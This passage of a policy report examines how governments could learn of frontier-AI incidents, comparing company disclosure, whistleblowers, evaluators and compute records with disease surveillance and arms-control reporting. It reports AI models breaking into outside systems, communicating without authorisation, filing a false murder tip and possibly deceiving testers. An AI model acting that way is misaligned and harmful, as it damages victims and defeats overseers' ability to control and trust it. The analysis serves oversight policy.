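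But probably no current rule would have required such a report. Unauthorised communication between models can happen without harming anyone or deceiving the developer. A duty that starts when "the company" discovers something is also vague when one team has seen it and the managers haven't. New York's test, having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, suits this problem better than California's test of discovery.

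Reporting quickly can also lead to mistakes. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should have avoided such strong claims about what they believed. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A rule could ask for the bare facts at once and an explanation later. That would have suited this case well, because a software company doesn't have to know what an intruder believed in order to shut it out.

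### What companies volunteer

The notice lags in the table are short. Warning the victims of a break-in took three days, the same time OpenAI took to announce its Navier–Stokes result. But the table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed, so it doesn't show that companies report bad news as promptly as good news. If a company found a break-in last winter and decided to say nothing, the notice lag is still growing and the incident is missing from the table.

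*Selective disclosure* means choosing what to publish according to how it will look. A company doesn't need a law to make it announce a mathematical breakthrough, because the news attracts customers, investors and researchers, but announcing a break-in may attract lawsuits and regulators. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the case was "completely without merit", according to the ABC report carried in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. According to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*, federal regulation is so light that the companies themselves decide when to report worrying behaviour.

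Developers sometimes have good reasons for delay. A company may need to fix a weakness before describing it, or contact the victims before they learn of it from the news. Anthropic did not name the outside organisations in its October report, and said some of them had asked not to be named. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is silent for reasons like these or to serve its own interests.

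Published capability results are therefore weak evidence about incidents. A score on a hacking benchmark can rise whether there have been no break-ins or fifty. Silence isn't very informative either. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all frontier developers have a serious incident in a given year, and each of those has a 20 per cent chance of disclosing it. Of 100 developers, 10 disclose an incident and 90 say nothing, including 40 that had one. An official who hears nothing from a company should lower the probability that it had an incident only from 50 per cent to 40/90, or 44 per cent.

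Companies do sometimes publish things that embarrass them. In August Anthropic revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The following month Anthropic (2026) described cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. This is more candour than we would expect if companies disclosed only what suited them. But Anthropic chose when to disclose, and for early warning the timing matters as much as the content. An official who first heard about the missing filters in August could not have acted during the eleven months they were off.

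The known cases can't show how many others stayed hidden, but there is some evidence for one company. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic ran a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, which turned up the same four break-ins and no others as serious. The total can be estimated the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The first search found three break-ins and the second found those three and one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. This is encouraging, but the formula assumes that the two searches were independent, and the same company ran both with similar tools. The estimate would leave out any break-ins that both searches were bound to miss.

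In August Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told any government body, the people affected or the public. He wrote in September that its reply had not addressed the question. No other developer has published such a count, so nobody can say whether the known incidents of 2026 are nearly all that occurred or a small fraction.

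### Those with most to hide

The strongest objection to relying on reports is that the developers with the most to hide will report the least. A careful company searches its records and reports the problems it finds, while a careless company doesn't search and a dishonest one searches but keeps quiet. An office could receive plenty of reports and still miss the most important incidents.

The office could also draw the wrong conclusion about which developers are dangerous. Suppose a group of careful companies has 10 serious incidents and reports 9, while a group of secretive ones has 40 and reports 4. The office sees 13 of the 50 incidents, and the careful companies look more than twice as accident-prone. A similar bias may already affect the table of 2026 incidents. Anthropic has more rows than any other developer, but that may be partly because it searched more thoroughly. The Next Web's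 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search as a forensic exercise on an exceptional scale.

The reaction to Anthropic's October disclosures may have taught other companies that it is safer not to look for problems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and said it would not tolerate delayed notification. The anger was understandable, since the police had waited 81 days. But a company that had never looked for false tips would have had nothing to disclose and would have escaped criticism. If companies have to report only what they discover, they can avoid reporting by not looking.

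Other projects lie outside the rules altogether. An American law can't compel a Chinese laboratory to report to Washington, and a government is unlikely to make its own secret military project report to a civilian office. Even an international agreement might not solve this. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, and that this makes it hard for a country to prove that it has no secret project even when it is telling the truth. (A government can also lie in its official declarations, as some have under arms treaties.)

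The objection is right about the worst cases, but reports from honest companies can still be useful. Several companies that have disclosed incidents also have some of the most capable models, and an honest report about one of those models would be valuable even if ten weaker developers said nothing. Reading published papers instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a secretive company or a military laboratory needn't publish any. The objection is a reason to have other ways to find out what developers don't report, and supporters of reporting have proposed four.

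### Penalties

A penalty can only give a company a reason to report what it already knows. It may shorten the delay between discovering a break-in and reporting it, but it can't make anyone discover the break-in.

California's maximum fine is too small to do even that reliably. If a company thinks a hidden incident has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. That is one five-thousandth of $500 million, the revenue at which most of the state's reporting duties begin. The bad publicity from reporting the incident could easily cost more, so a purely selfish company would stay silent. The other three proposals could raise the chance of exposure, which would help as much as raising the fine.

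Federal agencies have broader powers to punish. CNA explains that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresented its safety by concealing known weaknesses, and that the Justice Department could use fraud and hacking laws against a company that recklessly allowed its AI to commit crimes. Both powers could frighten an executive far more than a California fine. But they apply after someone has discovered the concealment, and fear of prosecution may also lead a company's lawyers to advise writing down as little as possible.

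A well-designed penalty would therefore be heavier for concealment than for the incident itself. A company that reported a break-in within three days might pay only to repair the damage, while one that hid it might also pay a large fine. The law could also punish a failure to keep and review records. Otherwise a company could lower its risk of a fine by switching off its monitoring.

### Staff who speak up

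Employees can reveal what their company knows but has not reported. The OpenAI team that saw the early signs in late May was in principle in a position to do this, although it may not have realised how serious the signs were. Staff are also the most likely source of news about an undisclosed model, because they use it every day.

Many companies have internal channels for such concerns. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. These can help a company discover its problems, but the warnings go to the company, so they don't help a government if the managers already know and have decided to wait.

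California's SB 53 protects employees who go to the authorities if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. These employees may therefore report a danger that the company itself does not have to report. An engineer outside the safety teams who saw the same danger would not have this protection and would have to rely on more general employment law.

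Whistleblower protection doesn't help employees who don't know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues propose a government hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. They also want regular interviews with employees, like those in nuclear security and aviation. Interviews have an advantage over a hotline because employees only have to answer questions honestly, without first deciding to become whistleblowers. If officials interview 200 people every quarter, managers will also struggle to work out who disclosed a problem.

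In May, no employee could have reported Anthropic's April break-in, because apparently nobody at the company knew about it. Whistleblowers are also least likely to help in the places whose secrecy a government fears most, such as another country's military laboratory. Someone working there may face prison for speaking, and American law can't protect her.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can find what the company has missed as well as what it has hidden. Wasil and colleagues would model these evaluators on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who work on site and don't need an invitation. The evaluators would have privileged access to information relevant to security.

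Anthropic's agreement with METR is an example of a voluntary version. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to extend it. Preparing for an inspection can also make people look more carefully at their own records. Anthropic found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, before the evaluators had told it anything.

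Outside evaluators see much less, since they can watch their own tests and sometimes the public internet, but not everything a company does internally. They have still found new cases. In August the British government's AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The research laboratory Transluce spotted a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that probably had links to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

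Even an evaluator inside the company has an enormous amount of material to review. Anthropic's larger search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look. At one minute each, reading them would take about 153,000 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for roughly 480 people. Anthropic used Claude to review them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. An evaluator inside a company may have to rely on the company's own models to check those models for misbehavior.

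Evaluators can't find a system missing from the records a company shows them unless they have the right to search for it. They also can't read a model's intentions. In the emergency that Wasil and colleagues imagine, the testers can't tell whether the model is deceiving them. The external audits in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes, so a company with something to hide could refuse to take part or choose a lenient auditor.

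### Records from compute providers

The companies that rent out computing power could report on their customers, which would have the advantage that developers don't write the reports themselves. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to report on foreign customers who used their services to train AI models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024).

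Suppose a developer says it has trained nothing new, but a provider's records show that it rented 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, together they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above the American reporting threshold. An official could use the records to ask the developer a precise question, though they wouldn't prove that it had trained such a model. Answering falsely would be much riskier for the developer than staying silent.

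Compute records are almost useless for detecting incidents. A model needs very little computing power to submit a false tip, so the provider would see nothing unusual. The records also don't show what a model can do. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it, and one that divides its training among several providers might stay below the reporting threshold at each. Officials could catch that by adding the records together, but only if all the providers had to report.

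Thresholds based on compute also become less useful as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 a year from now at the slow end, and fewer than 2 × 10^24 at the fast end. A government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would make it cover more harmless projects.

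For foreign and state projects, chips may still give the best clue. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a country that wants a huge secret cluster must get its chips from a small number of sources. Smuggling weakens this check because it may leave no formal records. Barnett thinks a government would also struggle to recruit leading AI researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing, since so few people can advance the frontier. An intelligence service might spot such a project when well-known scientists stopped publishing or changed jobs, though it would still have to guess what the project's models could do. Researchers' movements would become a less useful clue if AI systems took over more of their work.

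## What disease surveillance and arms control show about open sources and official reports

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret weapons project from the absence of published papers, and his case helps to show when such an absence is a useful clue. Public health researchers have more systematic evidence, because they have measured how often news reports of outbreaks come before official ones. The members of the treaty banning biological weapons have almost forty years of experience with official reports that nobody checks.

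### Disease outbreaks

A government that discovers cholera may hesitate to say so, because the news can hurt its trade and tourism. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore also gathers reports from other sources. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the system that WHO set up in early 1997. A team collected reports from health ministries, WHO's own offices, newspapers, aid organisations and email discussion groups. Much of the news came through the Global Public Health Information Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system that continuously searched about 600 sources.

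The team first decided whether an event mattered internationally, for example because it was unusually deadly or could cross borders. If so, they emailed WHO's regional office, which asked the country's health authorities to confirm the details. They could also ask organisations working in the area, such as the Red Cross. Each week they sent a confidential list of outbreaks, including those still under investigation, to about 800 subscribers, most of them in public health. WHO's public website listed only outbreaks that officials had confirmed.

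Between July 1997 and July 1999 the team listed 246 outbreaks, and 71 per cent of the first reports came from informal sources. Where the starting date was known, the first report reached WHO a median of 18 days after the outbreak began, and this delay was similar for official and informal sources.

Researchers later repeated the comparison and got different shares, partly because they counted different things. Their studies are *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) and *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015).

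| Study | Period | Outbreaks | Meaning of "first" | First reported informally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grein and colleagues | July 1997 to July 1999 | 246 on WHO's confidential list | First report to reach WHO | 71% |
| Mondor and colleagues | 1996 to 2009 | 266 that WHO announced publicly | First public statement by anyone | 39% |
| Bahk and colleagues | June to December 2012 | 111 found in both kinds of source | Earlier of the first official and first informal reports online | 70% |

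The low figure is probably partly due to how sources were defined. If WHO learned of an outbreak from a newspaper that was quoting a health ministry, Grein's team would have counted an informal source, whereas Mondor's would have credited the ministry. The 70 per cent figure excludes 59 of the 170 official reports that Bahk and colleagues started with, because they found no informal match for them. With those included, informal sources came first for only about 46 per cent of the outbreaks. But a study that starts from official reports leaves out every outbreak that a government never reported, and those are the ones for which informal sources matter most.

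Official reports have become faster. Bahk and colleagues found that they trailed informal ones by a median of 1.26 days in 2012, while an earlier study they cite found a lag of 16 days for 1996 to 2006. The studies used different methods, so some of the improvement may not be real, but Mondor and colleagues also found that governments became significantly quicker. One possible reason is the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which requires governments to tell WHO about events of possible concern within 24 hours and lets WHO use unofficial sources. Another is that ministries gain little by withholding news that the press will soon report.

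WHO still needed official confirmation because some rumours were wrong. The team investigated 69 further events and left them off the list, mostly because they were not outbreaks or did not matter internationally. Four were unsubstantiated, including two reports of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated twenty years earlier. Other rumours were partly right. *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans* lists an unofficial report from January 2011 of at least 114 monkeypox cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory confirmed at least three, and some of the rest were probably chickenpox.

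A correct rumour can also get no response. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, GPHIN detected an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, China, on 27 November 2002 and alerted the authorities. The illness was SARS, which the world did not recognise until 12 March 2003, 105 days later.

WHO's team usually verified important events within 48 hours. A government could apply WHO's procedure to AI by asking the company about a leak or rumour, if the law required the company to answer quickly. When Reuters reported on OpenAI's Q* project in November 2023, officials had no routine way to find out whether the story was true.

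The high share of informal first reports is less likely to carry over to AI. An outbreak makes people ill, and their relatives, doctors and local journalists notice. Outsiders can also notice an AI incident that damages another organisation, like the break-in at Hugging Face, but a new ability in an undisclosed model affects nobody outside the company. Confirmation is also harder, because a foreign laboratory can test a blood sample, but nobody can test an undisclosed model unless its developer gives them access.

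### Nuclear fission and the meaning of silence

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, at the end of 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that one group tried in spring 1939 to restrict what others published about chain reactions. The attempt failed, and it took more than a year for physicists' self-censorship to become fairly complete.

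The journal Physical Review agreed to hold back important results. It did not publish the discovery of plutonium until months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a short summary of an article in Physical Review Focus. The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that Physical Review had so little to print that it now came out monthly instead of twice a month.

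Flyorov had good reason to notice that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and the paper passed without comment, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army, and he saw that the articles were missing when he got hold of some recent issues. Scientific Russia's popular account, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart research and build a bomb. The army released him from the front in 1943.

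The Kremlin had already been warned before Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The spies had more detailed information, but Flyorov had reached the same conclusion from public sources alone.

He could do so only because nuclear physicists had previously published so much. In February 1941 another Soviet scientist, V.A. Maslov, had based his case for military atomic work on numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). A reader who knew how much physicists had been publishing could see that something had changed.

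Silence is stronger evidence of a secret project in a field where everyone normally publishes, and Bayes' rule shows how much stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that a secret project exists. In a field where everyone publishes, the chance of silence might be 80 per cent if there is a project and 2 per cent if there isn't. Silence then raises the analyst's belief to 91 per cent. In a field where companies keep most work to themselves anyway, the chances might be 95 and 90 per cent, and silence raises the belief only to 21 per cent.

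Flyorov's evidence was between these extremes, because the war gave physicists other reasons to stop publishing. TIME noted that other learned journals were getting thinner as well. If the chance of silence without a bomb project was 30 per cent, the analyst's belief would rise only to 40 per cent. The gap was in the field Flyorov knew best, which would have helped him.

Frontier developers already withhold a lot of their work, so an official usually can't learn much from the absence of a paper. A change in one company's habits could still be informative. If a company had published steadily on a subject for years and then stopped, while continuing to publish on everything else, an analyst should ask why. This clue would lose its value once the company had been quiet so long that nobody expected its papers.

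Timing is another difference. Flyorov noticed the silence more than a year after it began, but his letter to Stalin still came about three years before anyone had a bomb, because the United States had to build enormous factories before it could use what its physicists knew. An AI company that stops publishing about a method may already have a working model, so an analyst who took a year to notice would probably be too late. Silence also doesn't show how far a project has got. Flyorov could tell Stalin that the West was probably working on a bomb, but not when it would be ready.

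### Biological weapons and unchecked reports

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It had 189 member states in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The treaty has no inspectors. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain's draft provided for on-site verification, but the Soviet Union and the United States removed that provision.

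In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year. By 15 April each state is supposed to send the convention's support unit a report on the previous calendar year, covering its biological laboratories and defence research, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The unit's chief, Feakes (2023), writes in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* that these reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", though people often call them declarations. His staff have no mandate to check whether the reports are true.

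Participation has grown slowly. Seventeen states (16 per cent of members) filed in 1987, 100 (54 per cent) in 2023, and a record 113 in 2024. Thirty-five members had never filed by August 2025.

Few officials read other countries' reports regularly. In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025), Feakes described a poll of about 60 officials who deal with the reports. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at those from other countries, and 29 per cent never did. The public can't make up for this, because states had restricted 65 per cent of that year's reports to other governments.

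The Soviet Union exposed the system's greatest weakness, which is that a perfect filing record is no evidence of compliance. Just before signing the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, and the programme violated the treaty from the day it came into force. An apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran a top-secret part of it, which used genetic engineering to create new strains of dangerous microbes, according to CISSM. Yet Feakes lists Russia among only nine members that have filed a report every year since 1987.

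Those early Soviet reports must have left out or disguised the weapons work, since the programme remained secret and honest reports would have exposed it. The forms made this easier because until 1991 they covered only four subjects and had no section on past weapons programmes. A government could have listed a weapons laboratory as an ordinary research institute, and nobody would have visited to check.

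Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the Soviet biological weapons programme after he became leader, but others thwarted him. Similarly, a company's managers can sign a report without knowing what one of their teams has seen. Even later Russian reports have not settled the matter. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that outsiders did not know what had happened inside three Russian military laboratories since 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

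A false or incomplete report can still be useful to someone who has other information. In April 2025 The Washington Times (2025) covered an American government report alleging that China's yearly submissions had omitted two military laboratories, in Beijing and Lingbao. This is a rival's accusation, not an established fact, but the United States could make it only because China had submitted a list.

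The treaty's members have not agreed on a remedy. Talks on a binding verification protocol stopped in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how diplomats were still arguing in August over the text of a report on strengthening the treaty, with a final session planned for December.

The Soviet case is a good guide to what a hostile government would report about its own AI projects, but it is too pessimistic about companies, because a government can fine a company or send in auditors, as Illinois will from 2028, but can't do either to another country. The yearly reports were also never designed for early warning. An event at a random time in the year is on average about nine and a half months old by the April deadline, and many states file late.

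### Two channels, but often one source

Bahk and colleagues conclude that official and informal surveillance complement each other, and the other two cases support this. Soviet spies could confirm what Flyorov had guessed from the journals. The biological weapons reports had no comparable check, and a state could file them regularly for years while breaking the treaty.

Two sources of information complement each other best when they miss different things. Suppose that open sources reveal 60 per cent of important developments and official reports reveal 50 per cent. A government that uses both will learn of 80 per cent if the misses are independent, but still only 60 per cent if companies report just what they have already published.

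AI differs most from disease in who holds the information. Thousands of people who don't answer to a health ministry may see part of an outbreak, so a newspaper can contradict the ministry. A few private companies hold most of the important information about frontier AI, and they write both the public system cards and the reports to officials. A company that wants to hide a model can leave it out of both. A government that compares the cards with the reports will find some inconsistencies, but it also needs information that the company doesn't control, such as accounts from employees, outside evaluators and suppliers of computing power.

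Having so few companies to monitor also helps. WHO has to follow events in almost every country, often through overworked local officials. A government could check most of the world's frontier AI work by sending inspectors to perhaps a dozen companies, though some would be in countries that wouldn't let them in.
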